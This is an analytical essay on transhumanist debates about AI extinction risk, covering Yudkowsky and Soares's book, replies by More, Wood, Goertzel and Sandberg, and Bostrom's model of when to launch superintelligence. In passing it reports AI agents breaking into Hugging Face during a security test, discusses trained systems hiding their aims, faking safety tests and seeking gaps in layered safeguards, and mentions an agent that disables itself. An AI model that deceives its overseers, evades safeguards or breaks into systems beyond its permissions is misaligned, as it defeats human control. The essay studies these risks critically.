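More then published "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", which compared the danger of advanced AI with what people would lose without it. David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, admired the essay but thought it offered a false choice. In *The rise of AI* (Wood 2023), he described that choice as either stopping advanced AI because it might go wrong or hurrying towards its benefits. He likened humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They can turn back or plunge in, but they can also look for a better crossing or build a bridge.

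More replied in a comment that he had never proposed to hurry without safety measures. In his essay, he had called for holding the creators and users of AI liable for harm and listed other measures that would slow development compared with doing nothing.

The two men disagreed more seriously about how to calculate the risk. More had quoted the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, which included the AI being able to act in the world, being impossible to control, having an alien morality and deceiving people. If a disaster requires all eight, their probabilities have to be multiplied. Eight independent conditions at 50% each give a combined probability of 0.4%, but at 90% each they give 43%. The conditions are not independent, though, since a machine that improves itself is probably also harder to control.

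Wood objected that this covers only one route to disaster. Somebody might also hack an AI, or it might have a design flaw or interact with other AIs in ways nobody foresaw. He said that these risks add up instead of multiplying. Four independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total of 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 18.5%. Both methods are correct, since More was multiplying the conditions within one route and Wood was combining the risks of separate routes. More conceded most of this in a comment. He had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach" and accepted Wood's for AI risks in general, but said he had been writing only about the doom scenario. Even for that scenario, the list can mislead, because it requires that there be only one AI, and a thousand machines acting together could also kill everyone.

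Wood and More also differed over regulation. Wood wanted rules that let companies learn from mistakes when a failure would do local harm, but demand much more care when it could ruin everyone. More believed that real agencies seldom behave so sensibly, because they have bad incentives and the companies they regulate often capture them. His example was the American nuclear regulator. He preferred to rely on liability, contracts and insurance. Those work well for ordinary accidents, but not for an extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

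Wood calls himself a singularitarian. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a chapter from his 2022 book, he says AGI could arrive within a few decades and would be very hard to control once it began to emerge. He thinks some outcomes would be deeply harmful and others profoundly good. He rejects the hope that a superintelligence would automatically have superior ethics, because clever people are not reliably more ethical than others, and a machine's own ethics might give us as little weight as builders give to ants. Even a machine with good values could have defects, or its makers might have prevented it from refusing a harmful order.

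Wood wants people to hear about both the danger and the benefits. In 2025 he wrote that highlighting the dangers was "necessary but not sufficient", and that causing panic would be counterproductive. He has also proposed reducing the risk from AI by funding experiments that might rejuvenate middle-aged mice. People who expect to die of ageing have a reason to gamble on a superintelligence that might save them, and they would have less reason to hurry if ordinary research showed that ageing could be treated. Wood is the part-time executive director of the foundation that runs these experiments, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sensible. It also lets transhumanists care about deaths from ageing without rushing AGI.

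Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, rejected the extinction framing without dismissing the danger. He wrote that Yudkowsky was probably right about the eventual destruction of humanity, unless a superintelligence that shares human values already exists. But he objected to what he called "defeatist rhetoric", because people were still here and could still learn and work. He also doubted that a moratorium would stop secretive developers, and wanted to spread power more widely instead.

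### What the 2025 book added

More and Wood were responding to arguments Yudkowsky had made in interviews and articles. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Much of the book explains the four-premise argument of the 2000s to general readers, but it also updates the argument to reflect how engineers now make AI.

In the older argument, programmers write a goal into a machine and get it wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers now set up a process that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, instead of writing the goal themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a system as "grown" and not "crafted". Its makers can look at every number, but they cannot tell from the numbers what the system is trying to do.

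Training rewards behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is high scores may give identical answers until the second finds another way to get high scores. The book compares training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. They came to enjoy sweet food and sex, and people later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

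This makes the old problem of specifying human values worse, because even with a perfect description of them, nobody has a reliable way to make a trained system adopt it as its aim. The comparison with evolution is loose, since engineers can study a system's behaviour, change the training and try again, while nothing in evolution checked what our ancestors wanted. But this approach works only while the system is too weak to hide its aims or resist correction.

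Yudkowsky and Soares attach conditions that their title omits. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding. Under those conditions they mean the claim literally, and they say they are not exaggerating for effect. They chose a title that states certainty because they think the outcome is easy to predict even though the steps are not, as with an ice cube melting in hot water. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with a novice who faces a chess program, because superintelligence has no track record.

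The book therefore claims that superintelligence built with today's methods would certainly cause extinction. For superintelligence in general, it treats extinction as only the default outcome, because people might someday learn to build one safely. It calls for an international agreement to stop development until they do.

### Goertzel's reply

Ben Goertzel, who was still building AGI systems, had rejected an earlier version of this claim in 2010 as the "Scary Idea". His reply to the book on 1 October 2025, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, agrees that nobody can be certain AGI will not cause human extinction. But it calls the leap from this uncertainty to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". The same day, Clark (2025), another veteran of the Extropians' mailing list, posted *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* to a successor to that list, saying he agreed with nearly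 everything Goertzel had said.

Goertzel mainly disputes the premise that intelligence and goals vary independently. He accepts that somebody could in theory combine great intelligence with stupid values, but thinks that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. He writes that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that people extend their compassion further than other mammals do. He adds that developers can already influence the behaviour of language models through training.

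Neither example supports his claim much. Mammals nurse their young and many live in groups, which probably explains their warmth better than intelligence does, and a machine would not share that history. The example of language models even suggests the opposite of his claim, because if trainers can push a model's values in whichever direction they like, its values do not follow from its intelligence.

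The example does support a more modest hope, that people can give an AGI good values if they try. Goertzel says that nobody will pick a mind at random from all possible minds. He says people will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values, and will raise them through useful work in education, health care and science. The book's point about training directly challenges this plan, because a trainer can choose which behaviour to reward but may not be able to tell which of many possible aims produced it. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist writer, commented under Goertzel's essay that a well-raised AGI might still become a psychopath, as a human child might, but the comparison is limited because a child who turns out badly can hardly kill everyone.

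Goertzel also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. Another commenter pointed out that the book's claim covers only machines built with something like current technology. Goertzel's own system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and other methods, so the claim might not apply to it, though Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably ask how much of the system anyone could understand.

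In Liron Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), Goertzel defended his view at length against Shapira, who hosts a show about the danger of AI. The two agree on a good deal, including that a superintelligence could kill everyone. Goertzel expects AGI in about 2029 and a massive increase in its abilities six to twelve months later, so he largely accepts the premise of fast self-improvement. He calls the claim that intelligence and goals are independent "a very dishonest and misleading idea". He thinks a brilliant mind with awful values probably could exist, but says that what matters is how likely anyone is to build one. He also dismisses the premise that a superintelligence would want to accumulate resources, which he regards as a projection of passing human concerns.

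Goertzel acknowledged that he had tried to prove that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it started out nasty, and had not convinced himself. He thought he had a good mathematical argument that a compassionate superintelligence would probably stay compassionate while rewriting itself. But the argument requires a machine powerful enough to predict the effects of each change, and he could not extend it to a machine about as intelligent as a person. This gap is serious because he thinks the most dangerous period is between the first AGI and superintelligence, when governments and companies may fight for control. He wants many groups to develop AGI openly, so that no single government or company controls it.

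Goertzel's team has already seen small-scale failures in its experimental agent OmegaClaw, which can rewrite its own code. The agent sometimes misunderstands what its user wants. It also occasionally disables itself, so the team changed it to test modifications on a copy first. The system was too weak to be dangerous, and Goertzel had not yet given it the compassionate goals his hopes depend on.

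When Shapira asked Goertzel for his probability of doom, he said that nobody had a rational way to estimate it and offered "π percent". Shapira then described an imaginary dial that could halve the time everyone needed for their next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would use it, because he expected to reach AGI before the large companies and would still do so if everyone went twice as fast. But he would also be first if everyone went half as fast, so this is no reason to prefer speed. A better reason is his view that people without AGI will keep inventing terrible weapons, and that a beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself.

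### The Humanity+ discussion

On 9 January 2026 Humanity+ brought together Yudkowsky, More, Anders Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More, who had all known each other since the days of the Extropians' list. In the invitation, *AI and Human Change* (2025), Vita-More complained that the debate had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration". The four spoke without a moderator. The fullest written account is *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording on the website Stellar Moments. Prisco wrote another for Mindplex, *An extropian festival* (2026), in which he clearly sided with the supporters of AI.

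More argued that anyone who counts the risk of building AGI must also count the risk of not building it. Everyone now alive is dying of ageing, he said, and AGI could help. Yudkowsky told the group that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". More's argument holds only if there is a reasonable chance of surviving AGI. If Yudkowsky's prediction is right, AGI would kill the people More hopes it could save from ageing.

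More's other main objection was that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could stop people from building AI, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to human freedom. When Vita-More asked how to deal with people who broke an agreement, Yudkowsky imagined a treaty between the United States and China under which nobody builds superintelligence. If North Korea built it anyway, the two countries would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons, because they would fear AI more than nuclear weapons. Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

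A treaty that restricts large data centres need not be tyrannical, since most people will never own one. Sandberg agreed that treaties can have enormous force, but said that AI would become harder to monitor as it grew smaller and more efficient, whereas nuclear weapons require huge enrichment plants. If a superintelligence could one day run on a few ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch far more people, which would make More's fear much more realistic. According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky's position allows more coercion than anyone would be comfortable with.

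More found the book compelling as a story but not as a proof. He asked why many differently trained AIs should all turn against people, and why they would not settle for good enough results. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with "a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you" would look the same to you as a machine with one. Bill Gates wants many things, he said, but is not going to give you a billion dollars. This is a good reply to the claim that having many goals makes a machine safe, but it does not explain why none of the thousand would be friendly. A machine satisfied with a modest amount of everything might also leave most of the world alone.

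More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, because they were running out of good training data and had, in his view, done nothing truly novel. In Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, he is equally sceptical that they will solve ageing in the immediate future. Todd's comparison of past forecasts with events gives some reason to distrust such doubts, since most forecasters had underestimated AI's progress. If More is right, a pause in training larger language models would delay few cures for ageing, which weakens one of his objections to the pause letter. Yudkowsky replied that his argument did not depend on language models. He expects a similar result from any "black box", a system whose makers cannot understand how it works.

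Sandberg thought approximate safety might be enough. He compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that a failure gets through only where the holes line up. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous failures, only one failure in a thousand would get past all three. But over a thousand such failures, the chance of stopping every one is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, and thought the practical question was whether people could add enough layers.

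Yudkowsky replied that his title did not say that AI "might maybe possibly kill you". His remark about research that tries to read what an AI is thinking is a stronger answer. He compared that research to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and getting smarter. Such an opponent would look for gaps in the safeguards, so their failures would no longer be independent and the calculation above would be far too optimistic.

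Layers of safeguards are more promising against weaker AI and against people who misuse it. Sandberg considered such misuse the more concrete near-term danger. Stellar Moments reports that he said he had nearly synthesised a bioweapon with a language model's help, probably meaning that he had worked out a method.

Vita-More objected to absolutist thinking. On her AI project's page, she writes that metaphors such as the paperclip maximiser "collapse possibility into inevitability". The metaphor describes a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. She argues that it assumes rigid goals and leaves out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems.

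Yudkowsky said that he invented the paperclip maximiser, though Sandberg thought he might have been the one who invented it. Yudkowsky meant it as an example of makers who had completely lost control of their machine's goals. In that sense, the metaphor does not require a fixed goal, because a machine that changes its goals can change them for the worse. Vita-More is right, though, that a metaphor cannot show how likely people are to lose control. Yudkowsky relies on the book's argument about training to show that.

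Both accounts also describe an alternative that Stellar Moments attributes to Vita-More and calls "bilateral alignment". People would take some account of what machines prefer, and the two sides would live together by trade and compromise. More had made a related argument in 2023, based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But the stronger party has reason to trade only if taking what it wants would be harder, and the principle does not guarantee the weaker party enough to live on.

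### Merging with machines

Some transhumanists hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI. Kurzweil, who opened the January event, gave his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* the subtitle *When We Merge with AI*. If devices connected to the brain let people think with the help of machines, the superintelligence would be an extension of people who already care about each other, so nobody would need to control a separate machine with its own aims.

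Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky is sceptical of merging with AI. One difficulty is that connecting a black-box AI to a brain would not make it easier to understand. Another is that the human part might soon contribute very little. Kurzweil expects people to multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. If that meant a million times as much computation, the biological brain would do only about a millionth of the thinking, and the merged mind's values might depend almost entirely on its artificial part. Merging may also come too late, since companies can train an AI without waiting for a safe brain implant.

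Yudkowsky has more hope for making people more intelligent. Many humans "start out friendly", he told the others, and one can tell whether an attempt to make them smarter has succeeded. But a young AI that says the right things today may not be on our side once it is vastly smarter than we are. Sandberg favours whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. He admits this would be slow and expensive, but says the emulation would keep its human values, at least at first.

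Yudkowsky was receptive to this idea. According to Stellar Moments, he imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people who would modify one of their number, observe the changes, and proceed carefully until they were intelligent enough to solve alignment. The modified person might become clever enough to deceive the other ninety-nine, a weakness Vinge would have recognised. Still, the plan shows that Yudkowsky remains a transhumanist. He wants to halt AI, but one of his few hopes for what should follow is human enhancement.

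### Fact, values and wording

Yudkowsky was mostly right that the four differed about facts. If he and More agreed that a superintelligence built soon had a 95% chance of killing everyone, More would have no case for building one, and if they agreed on 0.1%, Yudkowsky would have no case for bombing anybody. But at 10% they might still disagree, because they would have to weigh the risk against deaths from ageing and the loss of freedom under a ban.

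| Question in dispute | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will a well-raised AGI have good values? | Fact | Tests on more and more capable systems, if those systems cannot fake the results |
| Can layers of safeguards hold a superintelligence? | Fact | Their record against weaker AI, but only in part |
| Will current methods lead to superintelligence? | Fact | Probably the next few years of research |
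| Would merging keep human values in charge? | Fact | Experiments with brain implants, which may come too late |
| Could governments enforce a ban without tyranny? | Fact | How much computing power dangerous AI turns out to need |
| How much freedom should people give up for safety? | Values | No experiment |
| How much risk should people accept to escape ageing? | Values | No experiment |
| Did More's essay allow only two choices? | Wording | The safety measures listed in it |
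| Does the book call beneficial AGI impossible? | Wording | The conditions in its text |

Vita-More's complaint about inevitability is about more than wording. Yudkowsky thinks that everyone would die, so a milder title with "might" would have misstated his view without resolving the disagreement. Cannon's complaint is closer to a dispute about wording alone, since he largely accepts the danger and objects to the despair, though he and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether a ban could work.

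## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of how much risk of extinction to accept

If AGI might end deaths from ageing, as More hopes, people have to decide how large a risk of extinction they would accept to get it. Nick Bostrom raised this question in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) but did not work it out. He returned to it in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), whose abstract appeared in February 2026 in a post of the same name on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. In it, he takes the person-affecting view and asks when people now alive should want a superintelligence, judging only by how long and how well they can expect to live.

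Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as several writers had done, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient may die in surgery or gain years of life, but without it he can expect to live only a few more months. About 170,000 people die every day, so none of us is safe as we are. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

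### The 97% figure

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. In this model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if they survive its launch. Launching kills everyone at once with probability *x*, so the average time left after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

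Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The result is slightly too low, because people who have reached 30 have survived childhood and can expect to live past 73. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is 0.05 to 0.08% a year. If everyone's risk stayed at 0.07% a year for life, they would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Neither number has to be exact, since the threshold would still be 96% with 50 years and 1,250 years.

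The result depends much more on the assumption that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing for everybody. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would drop to 33%. The model also treats immediate death as the worst outcome, although Vinge had imagined fates he found more frightening than extinction.

Launching with a 97% chance that everyone dies immediately gives people an average of 42 years instead of 40. The paper's table of these thresholds is titled "Acceptable AI-risk", so readers may take 97% as a recommendation. Bostrom told one reader that it was not. He said the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and that it ignores many things that matter, such as who gains and who loses.

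Bostrom means extinction literally. The chance of a superintelligence with bad goals could be higher than 97% without crossing his threshold, because such a machine might leave some people alive. In a footnote he adds that the figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would agree to the second option, and the first is worse for anyone who cares what happens afterwards, since the 3% who survive in the second could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing people at random may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that the second option has very unequal results. Those may be good reasons to reject the second option, but they don't make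 the first more attractive.

### When waiting makes AI safer

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose that a superintelligence launched today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The risk would be 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. But people keep dying during the wait, so the best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer reduce the risk enough to make up for that year's deaths. Bostrom finds that the best wait in this case is 9.4 years.

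His formula for the best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it shrinks, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5, *r* is −ln 0.9 or about 0.105, *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> is 1/1,400. By the time of the launch, the risk has fallen to about 19%. Someone alive today can then expect about 910 more years, compared with 700 from launching immediately.

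If research halved the risk every year, the best wait would be 3.9 years, because most of the work would soon be finished. If it removed 1% of the risk each year, launching immediately would be best, because waiting would achieve too little. Long waits are best when the risk starts very high and research is slow but does help. With a starting risk of 99%, the best wait is 15.9 years if progress is the same 10% a year, but if there is no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

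The rate of safety progress therefore matters about as much as the risk itself, and nobody knows that rate. Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99% a year without claiming that any of them is correct. Yudkowsky might accept the formula but expect so little progress from present methods that he would still conclude superintelligence should not be built.

The model also overestimates how many people would die during the wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives the right average lifespan but makes death equally likely at every age. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. The rate is this low because most people now alive are still too young to be at much risk. With a death rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives a wait of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. That is too long, because the people now alive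 will die at a higher rate as they grow older, so a realistic answer lies between the two.

### Discounting, quality and the value of extra years

Bostrom next changes his assumptions about what people want. The table uses the same case, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waiting times are Bostrom's own figures, while the last column applies his formulas to the original choice between launching now and never launching.

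| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: all years of life count equally | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| Extra years are worth less to people who already have many | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |

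Discounting changes the waiting time by only two years, but it cuts the 97% figure by more than half. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, while one of 40 years is worth about 18. The 97% figure is correct only for someone who cares as much about the year 2900 as about next year, which few people do, though many transhumanists would say they should.

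If life after the launch is better as well as longer, people have more reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Even if that life were ten times as good as life now, the best wait would be 4.1 years, because a better future also gives people more to lose by launching at a 50% risk of extinction.

The last row allows for people who would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom uses a standard formula from health economics in which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. Without discounting, the formula makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35.

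He also considers giving priority to the worse off, as many governments try to do. He doesn't calculate waiting times for this, but argues that it favours an earlier launch. Old, ill or poor people have less to lose if the launch fails, and the old and ill may not live to see a later one. In the case above, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year would want to launch within about four months. A healthy twenty-year-old already has the death rate that the model assumes after a launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting while she is young.

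One reply is that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life, so the young have the stronger claim. Bostrom agrees that if this were true, it would significantly lengthen the best wait, but he rejects it. He thinks long life seems unattractive mainly because old people are so often ill and lonely, which superintelligence might change. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of their last year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more of it.

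### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The calculation so far has assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once researchers have an actual AGI to study, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. For about four months after AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year, then at 25% for a year, then at 5%, and eventually at 2%.

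If the risk starts at 50%, five years of preparation bring it down to about 39%. A 1.3-year pause after AGI arrives then brings it down to about 20%, and the best time to launch is at the end of that pause. If people could also speed up the first stage, the best plan would be to get AGI immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. They would accept six more percentage points of risk to launch five years sooner. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards the ability to build AGI, then be ready to slow down before putting it to full use.

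The advice to hurry depends on two assumptions, that the burst of progress happens and that the AGI stays under control during the pause. Bostrom allows for a general rise in death rates during the pause, for example from new biological weapons, but in his model the AGI itself can cause extinction only when somebody launches it. The "treacherous turn" he described in *Superintelligence* could come before then, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. If an AGI can do serious harm while researchers are still studying it, people have less reason to hurry to the start of the pause.

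Bostrom also models safety tests during the pause, which are usually too crude to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help because people can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In the five-year scenario, if people start out unsure how dangerous the system is, tests raise the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

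Better medicine would reduce the number of deaths during a pause and so justify a longer one. If death rates fell as soon as AGI arrived to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause in the five-year scenario would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. This supports David Wood's idea of reducing the pressure to build AGI by funding research on ageing. The paper leaves out cryonics, in which many transhumanists place their hopes. A person who died and was frozen during the wait might one day be revived. When readers brought this up, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would justify a longer wait, but noted that very few people have signed up for it.

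### Badly made pauses

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire in practice, even if the model favours pausing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another later. Work may move to secret programmes or less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI from companies to armies. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends, as More had warned in 2023. Enforcement could lead towards totalitarian government, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

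Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. However, he says the leaders are only a few months apart, so it would be short. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the dangers on his list. He worries most about a worldwide ban becoming permanent, because it would leave nowhere for the work to continue. He is more open to a limited agreement in which the United States and China stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that they have stopped.

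These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom gives none of them a probability, so nobody can weigh them against the benefits of a pause. He also doesn't list the ways hurrying could backfire. For example, a race to build AGI might leave several companies with it at almost the same time, and then none of them could pause for 1.3 years without falling behind the others.

### People who are not in the calculation

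In the LessWrong forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom begins by advising readers not to fixate on the numbers. He says he had planned to repeat the analysis from the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, but left it for later work "which might never get done". In "Astronomical Waste" he had argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that standard, launching after 9.4 years with a 19% risk of extinction would be far too early.

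One LessWrong reader compared the paper to advice for someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He wrote that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Bostrom had already said in the same discussion that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that he does not endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn something by studying one part at a time.

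This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it doesn't show how much the missing part would change the answer. Another reader suggested a test in which people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. With a 50% starting risk, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. Even this modest concern for future generations would cut the risk Bostrom's calculation accepts at launch by about two-thirds, from 19% to about 6%.

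The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation is wrong even about people now alive, because they want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom had noted in the paper that parents who worry about their children may prefer a later launch, but people with ageing parents may prefer an earlier one, and he thought these wishes would roughly cancel out. He told Kulveit that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had postponed.

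Bostrom's answer about families is fair as far as timing goes, but his answer about the end of the world is weaker, because the people who have this wish are alive now. An analysis of what existing people want should include it, whether or not future people matter in themselves, but Bostrom's model includes only what happens to each person's own life.

### Häggström and the charge of acceleration

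Kulveit also predicted that the surgery comparison and "swift to harbour" would spread as a vague case for going faster, and that people would mention the paper's disclaimers only when somebody objected. Bostrom answered, "That is plausible". He added that this happens to much of his writing, and that he has no special talent for staying on message.

Within weeks of the paper's release, the accelerationist who calls himself Beff Jezos praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), published on 20 February. Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, said that the paper summed up much of what was abhorrent in Bostrom's ethics. Both reactions largely ignore the possibility that Bostrom was only exploring one view among several.

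Bostrom's wording made this easier. He opens the abstract by stating that developing superintelligence is not like Russian roulette, and mentions the person-affecting view only in the next sentence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is also worded more confidently on his website than on LessWrong. On his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The same sentence on LessWrong has "becomes plausible".

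The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of arguing for acceleration. He counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views on AI, and accepts that Bostrom still considers extinction substantially likely and does not want machines to replace people. But he calls the passage that restricts the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions if anyone objects, while policymakers may still act on them. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, when one that also considers future people might come too late.

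Häggström correctly reports that in some cases Bostrom's models make it best to launch immediately even at a risk of 95%, but this holds only where waiting would make AI little or no safer. If research cut the risk by 10% a year, the best wait at that starting risk would be 15.5 years. Bostrom says the paper does not by itself support any policy, but he still offers practical advice. With "swift to harbor" he does advise moving quickly, though with "slow to berth" he also advises a restraint that many accelerationists reject.

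Häggström's strongest complaint is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation and risks only his own life, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused. Häggström thinks that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority to agree. Kulveit had raised a similar point about the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it, much as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. But the comparison with surgery is appealing partly because surgeons get the patient's consent before they operate.

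### Two meanings of "everyone dies"

Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares applies their words to a different event. If nobody builds superintelligence, today's eight billion people will die one by one over the next century or so, and most will leave behind children and a world that carries on, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would leave nobody. Bostrom measures both outcomes by the years of life that people now alive would lose, so he counts extinction only as a very large number of early deaths. People who call superintelligence an extinction-level event usually mean that it would be worse than that.

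Bostrom therefore challenges the extinction framing without denying the danger. He considers risks of 50%, 80% and 95%, and finds that in most of these cases the best plan is still to launch a superintelligence eventually. Someone who shares his assumptions could accept that extinction is the default outcome and still not oppose building one. To win that person's support for a long delay, a campaigner would also have to show that the delay would make the machine much safer, or that humanity's survival matters for reasons beyond the interests of people now alive.

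## 2023 to 2026: the charge that transhumanists welcome the extinction they warn of

Émile Torres, who condemned Bostrom's calculation, also makes the broader charge that some transhumanists who warn of extinction by superintelligence would not mind if *Homo sapiens* disappeared, as long as the right posthumans took its place. The New Atlantis had earlier accused transhumanists of using their warnings to excuse their enthusiasm. Torres's accusation is more serious because it implies that the people giving the warnings and their audiences fear different events.

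### The TESCREAL bundle

Torres is a philosopher and a former longtermist. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), proposed the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and modern cosmists hope to spread posthuman minds through space. Rationalists here are the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning and decisions. Longtermists hold that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

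Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. According to the summary in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they hold that this ideology drives the race to build AGI, although not everyone in the race subscribes to it. They call the promised utopia and the feared apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", because prominent figures who warn of doom also say that the benefits are worth the risk. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres explains that many longtermists are cautious because they want to be very sure that AGI will lead to utopia and not kill its makers. Accelerationists want the same future but think the caution is unscientific.

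The historical evidence starts with eugenics. Gebru and Torres trace its first wave to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who wanted to improve humanity by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. They say a second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. They place transhumanism in this tradition because eugenicists developed it. The biologist Julian Huxley, for instance, popularised the word in a 1957 essay and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

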